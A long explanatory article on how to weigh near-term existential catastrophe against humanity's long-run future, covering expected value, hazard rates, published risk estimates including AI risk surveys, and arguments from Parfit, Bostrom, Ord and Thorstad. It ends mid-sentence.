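# How to weigh near-term catastrophic risk against the long-run future

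## What does it mean to weigh the next few decades against the long-run future?

Weighing near-term catastrophic risk against the long-run future means deciding how much humanity's possible future should count in what a society does now, which is a problem in ethics and economics. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human history or ruin it for good within the lifetime of people now alive. Preventing such disasters takes money and effort that could otherwise help people in need today, but if humanity avoids them, it may have centuries or far longer ahead of it.

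Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend once. It could save 200,000 lives by buying bed nets, vaccines and food for very poor families. Or it could fund defences against engineered pandemics, which would cut the probability of human extinction over the next thirty years by one in 100,000, from 2% to 1.999%. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Terms, and whose interests count

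An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord names two besides extinction: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. A war that killed a billion people would be an unprecedented horror, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Near-term risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe within the next few decades, or within this century where a source's estimates are by century. The long-run future is everything after the next few decades.

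Economists and many philosophers use expected value to compare a sure benefit with a small chance of a huge one. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, cutting the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation, which is fewer than the 200,000 saved by the bed nets and vaccines.

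The malaria option wins on a person-affecting view, in the narrow sense of a view that counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. Suppose that 12 billion more people would be born if humanity avoided extinction. A one in 100,000 reduction in extinction risk would then be worth an expected 120,000 future lives in addition to the 80,000 present ones, and the total of 200,000 would tie with the malaria option. At roughly today's rate of 130 million births a year, 12 billion births take a little over ninety years. So anyone who expects humanity to last longer than that, and who gives a life that might begin the same weight as a life already under way, should prefer the pandemic defences, even though the facts about malaria and pandemics are the same. Equal weight is a big assumption, however, and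 many people reject it.

### Likelihood, loss and leverage

People who argue about such choices often run three questions together: how likely catastrophe is, how much the world would lose in it, and how much anyone can do to change the odds. The calculation above used only the loss and the change in the odds. If L is the loss and Δp the cut in probability that the money buys, then

expected value of the spending = Δp × L.

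The level of risk does not appear in this product. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1.999% saves as many present lives in expectation as cutting it from 50% to 49.999%, because both are absolute reductions of 0.001 percentage points. A relative reduction is a fraction of the existing risk, so halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, while halving a 2% risk removes one. The level can still matter indirectly, for instance if large risks are easier to cut. But showing that the risk is high does not show that spending money on it would do any good. For example, the Earth will almost certainly become uninhabitable one day, and the loss could be total if humanity still depended on it, but spending a billion dollars today would do nothing about that.

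In a later essay, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives three reasons for acting now against existential catastrophes, and they match these questions fairly well. Such catastrophes could happen in our time, they would rule out any later recovery, and concerted human action could prevent them. If any one of these is false, the case for spending the billion on them is much weaker.

### How risk compounds

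Getting through one dangerous period does not put an end to danger. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given period, provided none has happened before it. If the hazard rate is h per century and stays constant, the probability of surviving n centuries is

(1 − h)ⁿ.

At a rate of 20% per century, the chance of survival is 80% after one century, 64% (80% of 80%) after two, and about 33% after five. The five risks do not add up to 100%, because a catastrophe can happen in the fifth century only if none happened in the first four. The last column of the table gives the average number of further centuries that humanity would complete, which is (1 − h)/h.

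| Hazard rate per century | Chance of surviving 5 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | Average number of centuries completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | about 1 in 5 billion | 4 |
| 1 in 6 | 40% | about 1 in 83 million | 5 |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 999 |

We don't have to assume a constant rate, and whether it will fall after the present dangers pass is a large, separate dispute. If it stays at 20%, humanity can expect four more centuries on average, however long the planet remains habitable.

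### How long the future could be

A few decades are a very small part of a species' lifespan. Ord notes that humans have already survived for about 300,000 years, that a typical species lasts roughly one million, and that the Earth will remain habitable for about one billion more. Descendants who reached younger stars could survive for at least a thousand times as long. If the next thirty years were one second, five centuries would take about seventeen seconds, a typical species would last a little over nine hours, and the Earth would remain habitable for just over a year.

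Ord turns these spans into a measure of what is at stake. Let v₀ be the value that humanity realises per year at present, v̄ the average value per year over its whole future, and τ the length of that future in years. Then

value of the whole future ÷ value of the next century ≈ (v̄ / v₀) × (τ / 100).

If life is no better and no more plentiful than today, the first factor is 1, and a future of a million years is worth 10,000 times as much as this century. Ord thinks that each factor could be a billion or more. The argument for putting survival first relies on this ratio. It assumes that we can add up value across time and that the rate of pure time preference is zero, meaning that a benefit doesn't count for less merely because it comes later. Many economists discount the future more heavily.

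The future described by the ratio also depends on humanity surviving to reach it. Even at a hazard rate of 0.1% per century, the chance of lasting 10,000 centuries is about 1 in 22,000. For a 50% chance, the rate would have to stay at about 0.007% per century. Very long futures therefore add much expected value only if risk becomes extremely low and stays low, or if the future becomes valuable enough to offset the low probability of reaching it.

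### Published estimates of near-term risk

The best-known estimate is Ord's in *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe between 2021 and 2120 at about one in six. He put the risk from AI at about one in ten, from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty, and from nuclear war at about one in a thousand. These are one person's considered judgements. Ord defended giving numbers by saying that he would "love to be pinned down", so that others could try to improve on them. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, one in six comes to about 5% in any thirty years.

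*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, later listed Ord's total as 16% alongside other forecasts and called it the chance of extinction by 2100. This is imprecise, since Ord's estimate also covers collapse and dystopia. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) considers much the same event, a near-total loss of value this century, and puts the chance of avoiding it above 80%.

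The other forecasts came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction over short periods. According to the institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

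Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. Readers who commented on the summary noted that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed through months of debate may well be those who already took existential risk seriously. This is a reason to doubt the experts' higher figure, but only a weak reason to trust the superforecasters' lower one, because they earned their reputation on questions with horizons of two years or less.

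Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but cover only one danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median probability for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction was about 5%, according to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median was now 10% and the mean 18%, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. AI Impacts received 1,489 answers to the extinction question, and only about a tenth of the people it contacted replied to the survey. The two surveys may have drawn different people, so the doubling of the median doesn't necessarily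 mean that anyone became more worried.

A median also doesn't show how much these researchers disagree. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that, in what appears to be the same survey, a quarter of the answers were at 1% or below and a quarter were at 25% or above.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) quotes the version put to researchers, which concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That is close to an existential catastrophe, but the question gives no date. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got 10%. He warns that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, so they add no independent evidence.

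The Forecasting Research Institute's newest panel survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), sets a date but covers a much milder event, again the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel's median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from all causes and 10% from AI, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, the figure for AI falls to 2%. The 10% is not directly comparable with Ord's one in ten for AI, because nearly nine-tenths of humanity could survive the catastrophe in the survey, while Ord's estimate is for one from which humanity could never recover.

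The threshold for catastrophe can be lower still. In a late 2025 study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over several rounds. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. Estimates can also depend heavily on who is asked. After a Harvard talk in March 2026 about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 89 attendees gave a median estimate of 70% for the risk from unimpeded AI development, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

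A finding from the 2022 tournament's survey of the general public is more troubling. People who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a millionth as high as those from people who answered in percentages. The two groups may also have seen different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, speaking personally, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. That is plausible, but an effect this large could still seriously distort their estimates even if they are much less susceptible.

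None of these numbers is a measured frequency. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction through AI has no such reference class, and no tested theory from which to deduce its probability. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because they can observe and model the purely physical system involved. For AI, only subjective judgement remains, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on it, though not to forecasting itself.

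They are right that the figures don't come from a validated method. But the government still has to decide how to spend its billion dollars. If it ignores extinction because nobody can measure the risk, it acts as though the risk were negligible or beyond its influence, which nobody has measured either. The estimates are best used as a range. A policy that makes sense whether the risk is 1% or 15% is better supported than one that makes sense only if Ord's figure is right.

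Knowing the exact risk would not tell us how much the billion dollars could reduce it. Two of the surveys partly address that question. In the 272-expert study, the number of AI risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five when the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations. In the 2026 panel, the median estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 was 10% assuming rapid progress and 2% assuming slow progress. Both comparisons concern disasters well short of extinction, and neither includes what the change would cost.

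## Why would a good future make survival now more important?

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was "very much greater".

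If only deaths mattered, he would be badly wrong. With today's 8 billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the total war would kill just 80 million more. But the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, while the total war would end civilisation and all the history still to come. If civilisation lasted for the billion years that the Earth should remain habitable, and that whole history were a day, everything so far would fit into less than a second.

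Parfit's conclusion depends on how likely the survivors would be to recover. Suppose they had a probability q of never recovering. The 99% war would destroy a share q of the expected future, and killing the last 1% would destroy the remaining 1 − q. Leaving aside the deaths, which are few next to a billion years of births, Parfit is right only if q is below one half. If q is 10%, the difference between the two wars is nine times as great as the difference between peace and the 99% war.

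Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to the happiness that extinction would prevent. Other people think the mere sum of happiness has little value. They care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas may lie centuries ahead. The two groups might still disagree about how much a longer future adds. A future twice as long could well contain twice as much happiness, but it is much less clear that its best mathematics would be twice as good.

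He was right about most people, at least in Britain and the United States. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of the comparison in which the smaller catastrophe kills 80%. Among British participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and everyone dying as worst, only 23% thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. The figure was 50% among those who first read that a surviving humanity could go on to a long future, and 77% among those who read that this future would be better than today "in every conceivable way". The American figures were 19%, 39% and 67%.

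So part of the disagreement with Parfit seems to be about facts. In a separate American sample, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Sympathy for the immediate victims may also contribute. When the catastrophe left people infertile instead of killing them, the British figure doubled to 47%. The American figure rose only to 29%, which could be due to chance. But even when the scenario included a wonderful future, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the American ones still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference.

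### The premises

To get from a thought experiment about war to a decision about spending, the argument needs five premises:

1. Extinction is irreversible. (Empirical.)
2. If humanity survives the coming decades, it could have a very large and very good future. (Mainly empirical, though what makes a future good is a moral question.)
3. The value of that future counts in decisions made now, including the value of lives that will never begin if humanity dies out. (Moral.)
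4. People alive today can lower near-term risk by more than a negligible amount. (Empirical.)
5. Lowering a risk is worth the cut in probability multiplied by the value at stake. (A principle of rational choice, which people can reject on moral grounds.)

The earlier formula, Δp × L, then becomes Δp × V, where V is the expected value of what comes after.

Hardly anyone disputes that extinction is irreversible, but that alone proves little, since a child's death from malaria is irreversible too. Irreversibility matters here because it makes the loss as large as the whole future. The size of V is much more open to dispute, because V is an average over all the futures that might follow, including mediocre and bad ones and those that a later catastrophe would cut short.

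People who find the whole argument esoteric tend to reject its moral premise. The philosopher Nick Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) lays out a similar chain of premises, and his follow-up essay offers a version for these doubters. Most people think it would be bad to use up a resource now if that made life much worse for many centuries, and worse the more people it affected, even if the decision also changed which people were born. From this, Beckstead argues that improving life for an enormous number of future people is enormously important.

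This version is easier to accept, but it supports much less. Someone can agree that any future people should live well and still deny that it would be bad if there were none. The premise gives that person a reason to protect the climate or good government for the sake of people in the year 3000, but no reason to make sure that anyone is alive then. The argument for survival needs the stronger claim that it is a large loss if good lives never begin.

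### How a better future raises the value of survival

A present century is the value that humanity would realise in a hundred years at today's level. If survival is worth V present centuries, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × V present centuries.

| Value of what follows, V | Worth of a one-point cut in risk | The same, in years at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 present century | 0.01 centuries | 1 year |
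| 10 present centuries | 0.1 centuries | 10 years |
| 1,000 present centuries | 10 centuries | 1,000 years |
| 10 million present centuries | 100,000 centuries | 10 million years |

Suppose a programme would cut the risk by one point, say from 10% to 9%, but take away 5% of everything good in people's lives for a hundred years, a loss of 0.05 present centuries. If V is 1, the programme is not worthwhile, because the loss is five times the gain. If V is 10, the gain is twice the loss, and if V is 1,000, it is 200 times the loss. The results differ only because the value of the future does.

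V depends on both the length and the quality of the future, as Ord's ratio does, so ten centuries that are each a hundred times as good as the present one have the same V as a thousand centuries like ours. But continuing danger lowers V. At a hazard rate of one in six per century, V would be only about 5 if each century were as good as ours.

When V is 1,000, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth ten times as much as everything humanity will enjoy this century. Some readers will take this as a measure of what is at stake and others as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show which reading is right.

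### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, works with much larger numbers, and begins with what looks like a case for haste. Stars are pouring out energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people living good lives, so every period of delay before humanity spreads through space costs the lives that the energy could have supported. Bostrom estimates this cost for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which ours belongs:

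- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- With advanced nanotechnology, the resources around each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, which makes 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ for the supercluster.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating its surroundings would not need much more.
- The supercluster could therefore run 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human lives at once.

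If each life lasts about a century, a century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a computer could support a person, he repeats the estimate with biological humans. If ten billion could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives. That is still more than a thousand times the Earth's present population.

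Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although on these figures faster technological progress looks better than almost any other good deed. Bringing space settlement forward by one second would create more lives than any charity could hope to save. But an existential catastrophe would lose the whole future, far more than a delay would. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people today could realistically cause or prevent would last only years or decades.

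He puts an exchange rate on this: cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The paper gives only the result, but a short calculation reproduces it. Let N be the value that the mature civilisation would realise each year, T the number of years it would last without a delay, and p the probability that humanity ever gets there. The expected value is p × N × T. A delay of D years that raised the probability by Δp would change it to (p + Δp) × N × (T − D). The two are equal when

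D = T × Δp ÷ (p + Δp).

Since p + Δp can't be more than 1, D is at least Δp × T. For a future of one billion years and a cut of one percentage point, this minimum is 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years.

The exchange rate between delay and risk doesn't depend on N, the number of people the supercluster could hold, because N multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from failure. The rate is the same for 10³⁸ simulated people as for 10²³ biological ones, so anyone who finds the nanotechnology far-fetched can still accept that safety matters more than speed. The conclusion also doesn't depend on humanity lasting a billion years. If we had only 10,000 years ahead of us, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a century of delay.

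Later estimates put the loss from delay even lower. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the loss from galaxies receding beyond humanity's reach at about one part in five billion per year, so cutting risk by one percentage point would make up for about 50 million years of delay. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* compares the losses over a decade. Delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe would lose a thousandth, a million times as much. Since most existential risk comes from new technologies, faster progress would matter mainly through its effect on that risk. These comparisons assume that delay reduces risk, and a delay that doesn't would only lose value.

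The argument doesn't require utilitarianism. Bostrom allows for goods such as friendship, noble character and beauty, provided that a large part of value adds up across people and doesn't shrink much merely because it comes later. On a person-affecting view, however, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, and he calls preventing it "very important but not completely dominating", in the same range as fighting poverty or disease.

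Even this may change if people now alive could live to enjoy the cosmic future. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to assign less than a 1% probability that the necessary breakthroughs, such as a halt to ageing, will happen in their lifetimes. Present people would then lose something immense if humanity went extinct, but they would lose it just as surely if they died of old age before the breakthroughs arrived. They would have to balance safety against speed, while someone who adds up value across all possible lives should always choose safety.

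### Does survival therefore come first?

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, for such a person, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) turns this into a rule of thumb, called maxipok, for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It doesn't specify how to do so. In a reply that Beckstead published with his essay, Bostrom treats it as a separate question whether direct measures, such as asteroid defence, work better than indirect ones.

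The numbers behind the rule are large even without space settlement. Schubert and colleagues quote a conservative estimate by Bostrom of at least 10¹⁶ future lives, the total for a billion people at a time, living a hundred years each, over a billion years. That is about 1.3 million times the 7.92 billion deaths in Parfit's 99% war. The political theorist Matthew Rendall quotes a similar estimate, that extinction would be "something like a million times worse".

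With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the government with $1 billion to spend would seem to do far more good by reducing extinction risk. Defences that cut that risk by one in 100,000 would be worth 100 billion lives in expectation, compared with 200,000 for bed nets, vaccines and food. The defences would still be worth more if they cut the risk by only one in 40 billion.

A simpler defence of maxipok, which uses no numbers, is a bad argument for putting survival first. It relies on the fact that nothing good can happen to humanity unless it survives, but this doesn't tell us what another dollar spent on survival would achieve. A student has to stay alive to finish her degree, but she doesn't spend her whole budget on smoke alarms, because the first alarm removes most of the danger from fire and the tenth removes almost none. Survival is also not enough for a good future, just as the student needs textbooks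 to get her degree.

A defender of maxipok can answer that humanity's stakes are so much larger than the student's that even a tenth alarm would be worth buying. That is a fair reply if the alarm works, but nobody can tell whether a given billion dollars would cut the risk by one in 100,000 or one in 100 billion. The spending might even raise the risk, as when research on dangerous viruses leads to a laboratory leak. Beckstead argues more generally that one problem being bigger than another is only weak evidence that working on it is more important. We also need to know how tractable each problem is and how much effort already goes into it. A very large V makes small differences in Δp important, but we can't work out those differences from V.

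Other goods can also depend on acting now, so they can't always wait until humanity has secured its survival. Someone who dies of hunger this year will get nothing from a richer and safer society in 2100. Some choices with much longer effects may also have a deadline. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that early decisions, such as the design of the first global institutions or the values built into advanced AI, could permanently change how good the future is without being existential catastrophes.

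In such cases maxipok can give the wrong answer. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing its value by 5%. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, compared with 95% with it. Under maxipok the government is still the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts. Bostrom defends the concept in his reply to Beckstead, saying it works best if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. If they aren't, he accepts that a more complicated calculation is necessary.

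The public also seems to see survival as one priority among several. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 92% of an American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, and about 63% agreed that this should be society's highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

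Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median American answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual risk was 5%. In a Chinese sample, the figures were 40% and 15%. These answers may not explain the ranking, since an exercise that roughly halved the required likelihood left people's priorities unchanged. But they do suggest that people find it natural to judge the case for prevention by the level of risk, which is not a term in Δp × V.

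## Does a higher level of risk raise or lower the value of reducing it?

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that someone who thinks existential risk is very high, say 20% per century, will often have less reason than an optimist to believe that reducing it has astronomical value. He therefore thinks our habit of giving likely disasters more attention than unlikely ones can mislead us about existential risk. Thorstad accepts expected value and gives future lives full weight, so readers who accept the five premises of the argument for survival can't dismiss his argument on moral grounds.

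Later dangers shorten the future that survival makes possible, so the level of risk can affect V even though it is not itself a term in Δp × V.

### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord (2014) presented in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*. Ord found the value of reducing existential risk to be "large, but not overwhelming". Thorstad's earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), also credits Thomas Adamczewski for the model. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r. It also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

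A century counts only if humanity gets through it. The first century therefore contributes (1 − r)v in expectation, the second (1 − r)²v, and so on:

value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The factor (1 − r)/r is the average number of centuries completed, so at a risk of 20% per century the whole future is worth 4v.

Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks as they were. If humanity gets through the century, it will have gained v from the century itself and can expect a further v(1 − r)/r from the centuries after it. Getting through is therefore worth

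v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

The programme raises the probability of getting through by f × r, so its value is

fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out. Halving a risk of 20% removes ten percentage points, and getting through the century is worth 5v, so the programme is worth 0.5v. Halving a risk of 2% removes only one point, but getting through is worth 50v, so the programme is again worth 0.5v. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, Harris explains that if the risk is high, humanity probably has a short future to protect, and if it is low, halving it doesn't change the odds of survival by much.

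Since f can't be more than 1, even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth, which would be worth a trillionth of a century of human existence. He suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. With 8 billion people, a trillionth of a century is less than one year of one person's life.

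These values are far smaller than Bostrom's, because Bostrom multiplies a cut in risk by the value of a future that lasts a billion years. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, follows Ord in calling this kind of calculation the trivial model. The model multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by the probability of getting there. This century's risk is only part of the total risk of never getting there, though the two are easy to confuse. If every century carries a 20% risk, humanity will almost certainly fail at some point in a billion years, and removing the risk from one century barely changes that.

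Reducing the risk can be worth the money even when its value is modest. In the example of the government with $1 billion, suppose that every later thirty-year period carries the same 2% risk as the next one, and that the population stays at 8 billion. If humanity survives the next thirty years, it can then expect another fifty such periods, or 1,500 years. Pandemic defences that cut the risk by one in 100,000 therefore add an expected 0.015 years for all of humanity, or 120 million years of individual life. If bed nets, vaccines and food would instead save 200,000 people, and each lived another sixty years, they would gain 12 million years in total. The pandemic defences still do ten times as much good, though far less than the 100 billion lives that Bostrom's estimate implied.

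### Cuts in percentage points

A critic could object that halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, and that it would be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. This makes matters worse for the pessimist. If a programme lowers this century's risk by d, from r to r − d, its value is

d × v/r = dv/r.

A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% in every century, and 0.5v when it is 2%. In the government's case, if the risk were 20% in every thirty-year period and the money still bought a cut of one in 100,000, the pandemic defences would be worth 12 million years of life, the same as the malaria option.

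Which formula applies depends on how a programme works. Suppose several unsafe laboratories each add one percentage point to the risk. Closing one removes one point whether there are two or twenty, so the value is dv/r. A warning system that stops half of all dangerous outbreaks halves the risk, however large it is, so the value is fv. According to Sittler, Ord thinks removing a percentage point gets harder when few are left, which makes the relative cut the more natural assumption. He concludes that there is "no sweet spot" between a short future and a small change in the odds. But this is a claim about the cost of removing a point, which will differ between asteroids, pandemics and wars.

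### When later centuries are better

The simple model leaves out the possibility that later centuries could be far better than this one, which makes survival attractive to many people. Thorstad therefore lets value grow over time. With linear growth, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, and with quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r under linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth. He also considers cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a constant speed, because the volume it occupies would grow with the cube of time.

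The table shows what a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises the value of the cut in risk at every level of risk, but far more when the risk is low. Under quadratic growth, the cut is worth about 11,000 times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%. This is because growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, which we are much less likely to reach if the risk is high.

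Exponential growth can offset even a high risk. Sittler points out that if the risk is 50% per century, a population that doubles every century exactly makes up for it, so each century adds as much expected value as the one before. The world's population more than tripled over the last century. But such growth can't go on for long. Thorstad calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that economic growth need not make lives better at the same rate, and that demographers expect the population to shrink.

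However, growth can matter even if it doesn't last long. Suppose that every century after this one is worth 1,000v. With a risk of 20% in every century, getting through this one is worth v + 1,000v × 4 = 4,001v, and a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth about 80v. At a risk of 0.2%, the same relative cut is worth about 100v. So a pessimist about risk can still put a high value on reducing it, provided that the very good future starts soon. Thorstad's curves rise slowly at first, which is part of why a 20% risk lowers the values in his table so much.

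### Lowering the risk in every century

Some actions might make later centuries safer too. Ord's examples, as Sittler reports them, include lessons from nuclear arms control that might carry over to other weapons, and stable institutions that deal with new risks as they arise.

If an institution removed all risk for N centuries and then collapsed, the simple model would value it at N × v. Ten completely safe centuries would be worth ten centuries. A permanent effect is worth more. If an action cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century, forever, its value is

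f/(1 − f) × v/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut lowers the rate to 18% and raises the expected future from 4 centuries to about 4.56, a gain of about 0.56. A permanent 90% cut lowers the rate to 2% and raises the expected future to 49 centuries, a gain of 45. Thorstad finds these gains surprisingly small for so ambitious a change, since it lowers the risk in every century to come. The possible gain has no upper limit, though, because the cut can be as close to 100% as we like. A permanent 99.9% cut would add almost 5,000 centuries, but Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today could keep the risk down for millions of years.

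### Present risk and later risk

The simple model uses r for both the risk this century and the risk in every later century. A high r therefore gives a programme more risk to remove now, but it also makes survival less valuable, because later centuries are dangerous too. To see which of these effects produces Thorstad's result, let r₀ be the risk this century and r₁ the risk in each later century.

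Getting through this century is now worth v/r₁, since only later risks limit what follows. An absolute cut d is therefore worth

dv/r₁,

and a relative cut f, which removes f × r₀, is worth

f × r₀ × v/r₁.

Present risk doesn't appear in the first formula, and in the second the cut is worth more when present risk is higher. Sittler separates present risk from later risk in this way and finds that an absolute cut is worth more when later risk is lower. With r₀ at 20%, the values are as follows.

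| Later risk per century, r₁ | Worth of getting through this century | One-point cut, 20% to 19% | 10% relative cut, 20% to 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 0.05v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 100v | 1v | 2v |
| 0.1% | 1,000v | 10v | 20v |

If the present risk were 2% instead of 20%, a one-percentage-point cut would be worth the same as before in every row, while a 10% relative cut would be worth a tenth as much. So in this model, a high present risk never lowers the value of acting now, but a high risk in later centuries does, whatever the present risk is.

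Thorstad's conclusion therefore holds for people who expect the danger to last. He can reply that pessimists usually blame powerful technology, and that later technology will be more powerful still, so anyone who believes in a high r₀ should tend to believe in a high r₁ too. That is a claim about the future, which we can't test with the model. But it matters a lot whether it's true, because the value of a relative cut is fv multiplied by r₀/r₁, and so is proportional to how many times lower the risk will be after this century.

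Nobody knows r₁, and using its average can greatly understate the value of getting through this century. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that later risk will stay at 20% per century, but gives a 10% probability to a fall to 0.1%. The average risk is about 18%, and at that rate getting through this century would be worth about 5.6v. But the expected value of getting through it is 0.9 × 5v + 0.1 × 1,000v = 104.5v, nearly twenty times as much. A 10% relative cut in the present 20% risk is then worth about 2v, and almost all of that value comes from the possibility that the pessimist thinks unlikely.

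In the forum discussion *The discount rate is not zero*, one commenter draws a similar lesson from the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Over long periods, the average discount rate approaches the lowest plausible rate, because the cases with high rates soon contribute very little to it. Someone objects in reply that Weitzman gave no fundamental justification for this averaging. For survival, the principle of expected value justifies it, so people who distrust that principle when probabilities are small will distrust this result too.

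Risk in later centuries affects the value of reducing risk now only if we give weight to what happens in those centuries. Cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, however dangerous the year 2500 turns out to be.

### How long the danger lasts

The two-risk formula assumes that the danger ends with this century. It could last much longer and still come to an end. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through a short dangerous period. Let N be the number of perilous centuries, each with risk r, and let r₁ now stand for the post-peril risk, the rate that remains afterwards. A world that has reached safety is worth

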